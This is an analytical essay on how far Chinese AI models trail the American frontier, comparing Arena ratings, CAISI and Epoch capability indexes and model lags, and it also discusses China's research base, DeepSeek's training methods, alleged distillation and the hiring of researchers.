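Stanford HAI gave the 39-point gap as 2.7 percent, which is 39 divided by 1,464. That percentage means very little, because the ratings have an arbitrary zero point and a model's expected share of the votes depends only on the difference between two ratings. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would grow to 8.4 percent, but the American model would still win 55.6 percent of the votes in both cases.

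The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a 39-point gap is about five months of progress. This estimate is rough, since ratings can drift as new models join Arena, but it suggests that the "closed" gap there may be about the same size as the gap of several months on other tests.

Arena ratings also don't separate strong models well. When two models can both handle a request easily, the vote depends on taste, so a model that is far better at hard problems gains little from it. In a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argue that developers can privately test model variants on Arena. They also found that training on Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena. A high rating may therefore partly reflect tuning for Arena.

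### One score from many benchmarks

Several of the longer estimates use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, uses the simplest version. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives the equation

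probability of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

A model has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at a task when its capability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ. CAISI estimated both values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting five subject areas equally. Because the capability estimates account for difficulty, a model that scores 60 percent on a hard test can rank above one that scores 80 percent on an easy test.

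The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that it estimates two numbers for each benchmark, a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent on it. The slope measures how sharply scores rise with capability, and so how well the benchmark separates similar models. Epoch AI sets GPT-5 at 150 points, so the scale's zero is arbitrary too.

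CAISI converts its results into points, with 400 points for every tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. An increase of 200 points therefore roughly triples the odds. CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, so the ratio of their odds is

10^((1,260 − 800)/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

The rounded factor of three per 200 points gives a ratio of about 12. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, and if the two errors are independent, the ratio is between about 11 and 18.

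Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task 50 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. If DeepSeek solves it 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61 percent of the time.

The gap looks smaller in benchmark scores than the 14-fold figure suggests. On CAISI's test of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and DeepSeek 32 percent, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about five times DeepSeek's. The 14-fold figure applies to a single task of fixed difficulty, whereas a benchmark also includes easy tasks that both models solve and hard tasks that neither solves.

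Both CAISI's scale and the ECI assume that one number can describe a model's capability. That works well enough for ranking models that are good at the same things, but less well for models with very uneven abilities, and the leading Chinese models are often uneven.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to GLM-5.2

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by February it was within five Arena points of o1, though it was probably further behind overall. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that DeepSeek was about eight months behind at the time, although it had matched some important features of American models in less time than that. He thinks R1 looked better than it was partly because it came out just before a series of American releases.

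A few months later, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported a much smaller gap. Its *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) said the American lead had fallen from more than a year to less than three months. At the time, the company's index combined seven tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, none of which required a model to work through a long task on its own.

CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, the most capable Chinese model so far. It scored 93 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 75 percent for R1 and 92 percent for GPT-5, which was three months older. On Cybench, a hacking test, it scored 40 percent, compared with 17 percent for R1 and 73.5 percent for GPT-5. It scored 145.1 on the ECI, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed almost seven months earlier.

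That matches Epoch AI's seven-month average for 2023 to 2025, a period in which the lag varied between four months and 14.

In April 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, putting it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks in its technical report, which suggests a lag of about two months. CAISI's scores are consistent with both estimates.

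| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Translating software into another programming language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
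| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

On the first three tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and no more than seven points behind GPT-5.5. On the last three, it is at least 14 points behind Opus 4.6 and at least 33 behind GPT-5.5. The first three tests can also measure little further progress, because a model that scores 97 percent has little room to improve.

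GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, was closer to the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but it scored 42 percent on PortBench, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro and far below Opus 4.8's 61 percent.

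### Kimi K3's uneven results

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it was the first Chinese model to lead Arena's ranking for front-end coding, in which people judge web pages the models built. The same article reports that K3 did much worse on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems.

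A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely.

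| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding (Arena rating) | 1,679 | 1,631 (Claude Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 39% | close to 90% |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| ExploitBench tasks on which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

Kimi K3 leads Fable 5 by 48 points in front-end coding on Arena. By Arena's formula, voters would prefer Kimi K3's pages about 57 percent of the time. The lead is real, but it is in work that people can judge by looking at it.

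K3 was well behind the best American models in hacking but better than earlier Chinese models. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had scored 57 percent in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. The two institutes caution that their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

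Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested hacking, biology or the use of very long documents. Moonshot said in its announcement that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

### Looking back and looking forward

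A backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current capability. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. Most published lags are backward-looking, because a forward-looking lag requires a forecast.

scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3 from the first published results. Two American models released on 5 February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) and GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9), scored almost the same. K3 came out 5.3 months later, which is its backward-looking lag.

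But K3's score had a 90 percent range of 153.9 to 158.2. American models passed the bottom of that range about seven months before K3 and the top about three months before. scaling01 estimated a lag of 6.1 months by fitting a trend line to each country's best models instead of comparing K3 with its nearest neighbours.

The choice of index matters just as much. scaling01 found K3 only about one and a half months behind on the version of Artificial Analysis' index in use that July. Coding and agentic tasks made up 58 percent of that index, which suited K3. The ECI includes more mathematics, and K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath.

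The forward-looking lag depends on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Its ECI was about 161, an estimate that scaling01 converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. The trend for China's best models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview came out, with a range of about nine to 14 months. That date is just under eight months after K3's release.

The two lags differ mainly because the two sides improve at different speeds:

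backward-looking lag ≈ score gap ÷ the leader's recent pace

forward-looking lag ≈ score gap ÷ the follower's pace from now on

K3 was 5.5 points below Mythos Preview. Moonshot's models had been improving by 13.8 points a year, which would close that gap in 4.8 months. China's overall trend is slower and gives the longer estimate. Anthropic's models had been gaining 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18 without it, so the frontier will probably be well above 161 by the time a Chinese company reaches that score.

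Moonshot's own trend line reaches Mythos Preview's score on 23 December 2026, but this forecast is rather uncertain because it is based on a handful of releases.

| Chinese model | Released | Backward-looking lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 8 months | Mowshowitz's overall judgement |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | about 7 months | ECI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
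| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | about 5 months | ECI |

These figures suggest that the lag shrank in the first half of 2026, but they come from three different methods. The two CAISI estimates are the safest to compare, and they fell from eight months to six.

### Open-weight and closed models

The gap between open-weight and closed models overlaps with the gap between China and the United States, because the best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese and the best American models are closed. On Arena, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model fell from 174 points in May 2023 to seven in August 2024, when the best open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1. By March 2026, the lead had grown to 49 points, and the best open-weight model was the Chinese model GLM-5.

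The two gaps differ. In March 2026, the top Chinese model on Arena was a closed model from ByteDance, ten points ahead of GLM-5.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models on the ECI by an average of four months and eight points. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same four-month figure from Mozilla for Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level.

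An eight-point gap is larger than a four-month lag might suggest. Epoch AI notes that eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other. When the frontier advances in a few large steps, a follower can be only a few months behind the latest step and still have a large capability gap to close.

### Private tests and unreleased models

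Outsiders can't check all the tests behind CAISI's estimates. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, apart from a short published description. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from an outside foundation that shows them to few people. CAISI is also part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in how American and Chinese technology compare.

Without PortBench, the puzzles and the hacking test, DeepSeek V4 Pro would look about as capable as Opus 4.6, and its lag would be two or three months instead of eight.

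I still find CAISI's figure more convincing than DeepSeek's. A model can learn the answers to public questions during training, so a test it can't have seen is better evidence of ability. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to rule out mistakes in its set-up. The weakness also appears on CTF-Archive and ExploitBench, which are both public. But nobody outside CAISI can tell whether PortBench favours the way American models work. An independent private test of the same skill would help settle that.

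Another objection is that these comparisons use only released models, while American companies have stronger unreleased ones. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Counting from that date would lengthen the 11-month forward-looking lag to more than 12 months. In July, scaling01 thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably finished training their next models and were holding them back because of legal uncertainty over their hacking and weapons-related capabilities.

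Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but they probably hold them back for less time. Mowshowitz writes that DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it was at all usable, and scaling01 suggests that American companies' longer safety testing could add about a month to the true gap. Comparing only released models therefore probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. But it is the right comparison for anyone choosing a model, and the only one outsiders can make with any precision.

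### Closed, or steady at several months?

The case that the gap has closed is strongest for everyday use. If people prefer the best American model only 56 percent of the time, most users would hardly notice the difference, and price or reliability may matter more to them. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". Axios went further, saying in a headline that China had erased America's lead.

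According to Mowshowitz, Axios based that claim on Arena, and similar claims appear whenever a Chinese model does well on one prominent benchmark. China also looks further behind each day it goes without releasing a model, then appears to catch up when it releases one. A comparison made the week after a big Chinese release will therefore make the gap look smaller than its average over the year.

ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that show the gap falling from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. The trend is informative if Bloomberg used the same measure throughout, but the percentages themselves have the same problem as Arena's and can't be compared with those from other tests. On the ECI, K3 was less than 3 percent below Fable 5, yet about five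 months behind the American frontier.

Most people who have tried to measure the lag in months think it persists. Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and noted that its ECI was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. He also quoted an estimate of about eight months from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought K3's initial training was further behind than its later training. Dan Wang estimates six to nine months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says "several months or more".

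These estimates aren't fully independent, because several draw on the ECI. The UK's AI Security Institute provides a separate check by testing models on hacking tasks. According to Mowshowitz's summary of those tests, open-weight models were four to seven months behind before K3, compared with six to 10 months a year earlier.

The capability gap can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. According to scaling01, the length of software task that the best models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the leader can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as a model five months behind can. If the doubling time were eight months, the same lag would mean tasks only 1.5 times as long. A shorter lag therefore doesn't always mean a smaller capability gap.

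CAISI's reports are better evidence of a persistent gap than of a widening one. Its scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro show a large gap, but its next assessment included a Chinese model closer to the frontier. Better evidence of widening comes from the end of 2026.

### The gap in December 2026

On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Less than three weeks later, Artificial Analysis launched a harder version of its index, on which the best American model scored 58 and the best Chinese model 46.

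The gap then grew. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places in the ranking on 8 December.

| Model | Developer | Index score, 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 62 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI (US) | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google (US) | 54 |
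| MiniMax-M4 | MiniMax (China) | 47 |
| GLM-5.4 | Z.ai (China) | 42 |

GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Hydrogen aren't their companies' strongest models, but both scored higher than the best Chinese model, which ranked 12th.

In January 2026 the gap was only four points, with Kimi K2.5 in fifth place. Part of the increase since then comes from a new version of the index, so comparing the January and December figures can't show how much the gap grew over the year. The new version gives 60 percent of its weight to tests with private questions or answers, up from 45 percent, and 55 percent to complex agentic tasks. In its test of autonomous research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent.

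The change since October is more informative because the test stayed the same. The best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, so the gap grew from 12 points to 18. Release timing doesn't explain this well. The main American releases came in November, but MiniMax and Z.ai released new flagship models in the first days of December, and GLM-5.4 scored ten points more than its predecessor. The gap was still 18 points afterwards. Even so, six weeks is a short time, and one strong Chinese release could reverse much of the change, as K3 did in July.

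Turning 18 points into months is harder. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), published a week later, says that K3.1 Pro matched an American closed model within 93 days on a different index. That implies a lag of about three months behind that model, which may not have been at the frontier. The article also puts K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis' index. Huxiu scores it level with MiniMax-M4, and therefore about 18 points behind Fable 5.2, so EconoTimes may have used older scores for the American models.

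Chinese models have also lost some of their price advantage. In April, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. In December, according to Huxiu, GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, while GLM-5.4, which scored much lower, cost $5.08.

China does better when judged by its number of strong developers than by its best model. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of capable Chinese ones. The December ranking partly supports this, with models from five Chinese companies between 12th and 17th place. Having several strong developers makes China less dependent on any one company, but none of these models was within 15 points of the top.

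## Did China's research base produce the catch-up?

By 2026 Chinese developers were within several months of the American frontier, with about a seventh of America's compute. One explanation is that China's lead in papers was an early sign of a deep research base, which took years to improve its models. A doctoral student at a Chinese university in 2016 added to the paper count right away, but could help build a strong language model only after joining a company with chips and money. On this view, the paper count did predict China's catch-up, but roughly a decade in advance.

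The timing is consistent with the claim that China's research base produced the catch-up. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared the topics of Chinese and American AI papers and found that China's lag disappeared in 2018. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 about seven years later, long enough for the students of 2018 to graduate and gain experience. But much else changed in China over those years, so the claim needs evidence that connects the universities to the people who built the models.

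### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a Hoover Institution study, traced the careers of the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five main papers. It used OpenAlex, which records the institutions that researchers list on their publications. Hoover's June 2026 update added two more papers.

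| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At an American institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In the first study, 49 authors had experience in the United States, though most had spent only one year there. As a group, these 49 were also the most cited, with a median of 565 citations, compared with 249 for all authors. The 31 people who worked on every paper had more experience abroad than the rest. By the 2026 update, only ten of those 31 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

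Some of these foreign careers are probably errors, because OpenAlex can confuse researchers who share a name. Zegart and Johnston say DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but Exovera (2025), a consultancy, reports that he took both degrees at Zhejiang University. He then ran a hedge fund in Hangzhou. The study's list of American employers also includes a children's hospital in Boston and a fuel-cell company. Such mix-ups add false foreign affiliations, so the true share of authors who never left China may be well above 55 percent. OpenAlex also misses time abroad that led to no publication, but that is probably a smaller problem.

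The study is good evidence that Chinese universities can train most of the people a company needs to get near the frontier. It is weaker evidence that paper counts predict which country builds the best models, since a university can train excellent engineers without publishing much. Chinese universities also educated many of the researchers who now work for American companies.

### Z.ai, Moonshot and Tsinghua University

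Members of Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group, led by the professor Tang Jie, founded Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, in 2019. The group was best known for AMiner, a system for mapping the academic literature that Tang and colleagues described in 2008. In 2021 Tang's group published GLM, a language model that learned by filling in gaps in text, and Z.ai still uses the name for its models.

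Moonshot's origins are more mixed. Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, who had all studied at Tsinghua, founded the company in 2023. Yang took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh after Tsinghua, and while there co-wrote Transformer-XL, which let language models draw on much longer stretches of text, and XLNet, a leading language model of 2019. Wu published group normalisation, a widely used training technique, while at Facebook. Zhou co-wrote ShuffleNet, an efficient image-recognition network, at the Beijing company Megvii.

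The best-known papers Yang and Wu wrote before Moonshot came from American institutions, so they count toward the American total. China's total therefore leaves out some of the research experience behind Moonshot, though it includes GLM, which Yang co-wrote with Tang.

### What the Chinese methods save

A language model writes one token at a time, using all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, it stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information the token contributes. Each layer has many attention heads, which track different kinds of connection between tokens, and each head traditionally has its own keys and values. The stored keys and values, called the KV cache, can fill a chip's memory when the text is long.

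DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one short list per token instead, and the model reconstructs the keys and values of all the heads from it. *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026) gives the saving as a formula. With n heads, d numbers per key or value, and a short list of c numbers, storage per token in each layer falls from

2 × n × d to c

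DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads with 128 numbers per key or value, so it would normally store 32,768 numbers for each token in each layer. It instead stores 512, plus 64 that record the token's position, which makes its cache about 57 times smaller.

The practical advantage was smaller, because other developers already saved memory by letting several heads share keys and values. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists the cache at 70 kilobytes per token for V3, 328 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would need about 7 gigabytes with V3 and 52 with Llama, and the H800 chips DeepSeek used have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

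MLA mainly makes a model cheaper to run. V3 was cheap to train largely because its mixture-of-experts design uses only a small part of the network for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 took 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. Google researchers had done much of the early work on this design, and DeepSeek refined it by using many small experts, one of which is always active.

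DeepSeek's other well-known method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes it cheaper to train a model to reason. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. An earlier OpenAI method, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate what reward to expect. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, did without the second model. They had the first model answer each question many times and compared each answer with the rest:

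advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 16 of 64 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6, and training makes the right answers more likely. If the answers are all right or all wrong, comparing them provides no training signal.

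Shao and colleagues used GRPO on a small model, and its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. DeepSeek later used the method for V3, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and for R1. Eleven people wrote the GRPO paper, and three of its four core contributors did the work as interns from Tsinghua and Peking universities, which is a direct link between Chinese universities and a frontier method.

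Outside experts reviewed the R1 paper before *Nature* published it, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* calls rare for an AI company. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to add details about the training data and the model's safety. Nature Asia reports that R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without human examples, scored 77.9 percent on a mathematics test. R1, which had an extra stage of training with human supervision, scored 79.8 percent. So reinforcement learning alone produced nearly all of R1's mathematical ability, though neither version improved much at software engineering.

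Such inventions helped Moonshot keep pace with the industry, which is hard, but its methods didn't improve faster than the industry's. Moonshot estimates that changes to its design and training made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. K2 had come out a year earlier, and methods across the industry improve by about 2.8 times a year on the estimate used for the compute comparison.

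### How much came from published American work

Chinese developers built many of these methods on foreign ones. GRPO is a variant of OpenAI's PPO, and V3 learned to predict several tokens at once, an idea that Zhao and colleagues credit to Meta's researchers. Shao and colleagues took their mathematical training text from Common Crawl, an American non-profit's free copy of much of the web. Min and colleagues attribute China's rapid progress partly to open papers and algorithms, and partly to researchers who returned from abroad.

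DeepSeek's next flagship drew on work from both countries. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek says that V4 Pro needs only 27 percent as much computation per token as V3.2, and 10 percent as much cache, when working with a million tokens of text. DeepSeek trained V4 with the Muon optimiser, which the American researcher Keller Jordan introduced in a 2024 blog post and Moonshot later showed to work for large models. Paper counts don't include Jordan's post. V4 also uses a modified form of ByteDance's "hyper-connections" between its layers. Chinese companies evidently learn from one another as well as from American work.

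Patents give a broader picture of where Chinese inventors get their ideas. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, studied patents granted up to 2023. They measured how readily Chinese inventors cite American patents, allowing for the number of patents available to cite:

propensity = (citations to US patents ÷ US patents available) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ Chinese patents available)

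A value of 1 means that Chinese inventors are as likely to cite any given American patent as any given Chinese one. Fang and colleagues found that Chinese AI patents cite American technology more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese technology less intensively than other American patents do. Citations in both directions have become more common since 2005.

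SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a Stanford summary of the study, describes this as Chinese inventors citing American "frontier research" far more than the reverse. But the study counts only patents' citations of other patents, not of papers. Inventors, lawyers and patent examiners add these citations partly to establish legally what is new. The leading AI patent holders are companies such as IBM, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu, none of which built the best models of 2025, and frontier developers keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them. Patent citations are therefore decent evidence that Chinese technology still draws heavily on American technology, but little evidence of how DeepSeek or Moonshot built a particular model.

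Fang and colleagues also found that private Chinese companies cite the patents of state-owned companies and research institutions more readily than those of other private companies, by 0.533 to 0.467. This seems to offer only weak support for the research-base explanation, because research institutions account for just 0.212 of the 0.533. For American companies, the figure for citing research institutions is 0.475. The comparison is rough because the categories differ between the countries, but it doesn't suggest that Chinese companies rely unusually heavily on universities.

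### Distillation

Companies routinely distil their own models, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek, for example, trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into V4. The dispute is over developers who distil a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, about 3.4 million of them by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of training it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. DeepSeek had answered a similar charge during the peer review of R1, saying that R1 had not learned by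 copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on web pages that may have included AI-written text. Other researchers have since reproduced R1's basic method on smaller models, which makes DeepSeek's answer more credible.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation improved the Chinese models. If Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 7 billion tokens, less than 0.05 percent of the 15.5 trillion used to train Kimi K2. That is too little to supply most of a model's knowledge. But later stages of training use far less data. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, so a few million good answers could make a real difference to how a model reasons, writes code or uses tools.

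scaling01 notes that Fable 5 launched only 37 days before K3, too late to have shaped most of the training of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer. Mowshowitz thinks distillation was clearly part of K3's success but nowhere near all of it.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 is so much worse at hacking than at ordinary coding. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer could collect few useful answers about hacking to train on. But K3 also scored less than half as high as the best American models on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and safety filters don't block mathematics. A simpler explanation is that K3 struggles with very hard problems in general, though distillation may have made it even weaker at hacking.

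### What each explanation predicts

The remaining explanations are that following is easier than leading, that developers can train for popular benchmarks, and that American companies held back their best models. Several can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Who catches up | On which tasks | Does the follower lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong research base | Countries with many good researchers | A broad range | Eventually |
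| Following is easier | Any capable, well-funded developer | Those the leader has already mastered | No |
| Open research and software | Developers everywhere | Those that published methods cover | Only with ideas of its own |
| Distillation | Developers with access to leading models | Those on which the leader's answers are available | Rarely |
| Benchmark training | Developers that aim at the tests | Public tests with easily checked answers | Only on those tests |
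| Delayed US releases | Nobody, though the gap looks smaller | All | Only until the next release |

Developers in Europe, India and Japan could also read American papers, use American software, train for public benchmarks and query the leading models. Few got as close to the frontier as the best Chinese companies, so these advantages can't fully explain China's progress. But paper counts don't distinguish China from other places either. Europe published more AI papers than the United States for much of the 2010s, while South Korea reached third place in notable models with only 3 percent of the world's papers. The American company xAI, founded in 2023, came close to the frontier within about two years with few publications and an enormous amount of compute. China was unusual in having many researchers, several well-funded companies and more compute than any country except the United States.

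Chinese models' results across tasks fit benchmark training and distillation better than a broad research advantage. The models do best on public tests and visible coding tasks, and worse on private tests and very hard problems. scaling01 found that Chinese models would take the lead in late 2027 if the trend continued on Artificial Analysis' July index, which gave most of its weight to coding and agentic tasks. It found no such crossover on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index. scaling01 also warns that the two fastest-improving Chinese companies may have been lucky with risky bets.

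Chinese models have led or drawn level on particular tasks. K3 came first on Arena's ranking for front-end coding and matched Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that make efficient use of a chip. Developers can quickly measure success on both tasks and train for it. Across a broad range of tasks, however, Chinese models have remained behind. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 Pro trailed the frontier by three to six months in reasoning.

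Chinese researchers have sometimes led in methods, though. MLA, which shrinks a model's cache, and GRPO, which removes the need for a second model in training, were both new, and developers elsewhere have adopted GRPO. A company can't learn these methods by copying answers from Claude or ChatGPT, so they are the best reason to think that Chinese research contributed something the other explanations leave out.

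That contribution could have been small and still fit the record. If the compute ratio is right, the earlier comparison of compute and lags implies that Chinese developers got about 1.6 times as much out of each chip as American ones. Original methods could explain that, but so could distillation or the other advantages of following. Delayed American releases matter more for month-to-month changes in the gap. The gap on Artificial Analysis' index widened between late October and early December 2026, when new American models came out, as expected if delays had been narrowing it. But a gap of several months had already existed for years.

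### A few hundred people

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 lists nearly 300 research and engineering authors, according to TechNode's *deepseek v4 report shows multiple rd staff departures* (2026). ETO counted 37,377 English-language papers on language models published by Chinese institutions from 2019 to 2024. DeepSeek's seven main papers equal about 0.02 percent of that total.

A large research community could still help by giving companies more people to choose from. Suppose researchers' ability follows a normal distribution and one company hires the best 300 out of 30,000. Its weakest hire would be 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If the company could choose from 2.4 times as many researchers, the same ratio as China's paper count to that of the United States, its weakest hire would be 2.64 standard deviations above the average.

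A gain of 0.3 standard deviations is useful but easily lost. If the best 300 of the larger group moved to California, the company would have to hire the next 300, the weakest of whom would be only 2.39 standard deviations above the average. That would erase about four fifths of the advantage while reducing the number of researchers in China by less than half a percent. Real hiring doesn't follow ability this exactly, and experience with large training runs probably matters as much as raw ability.

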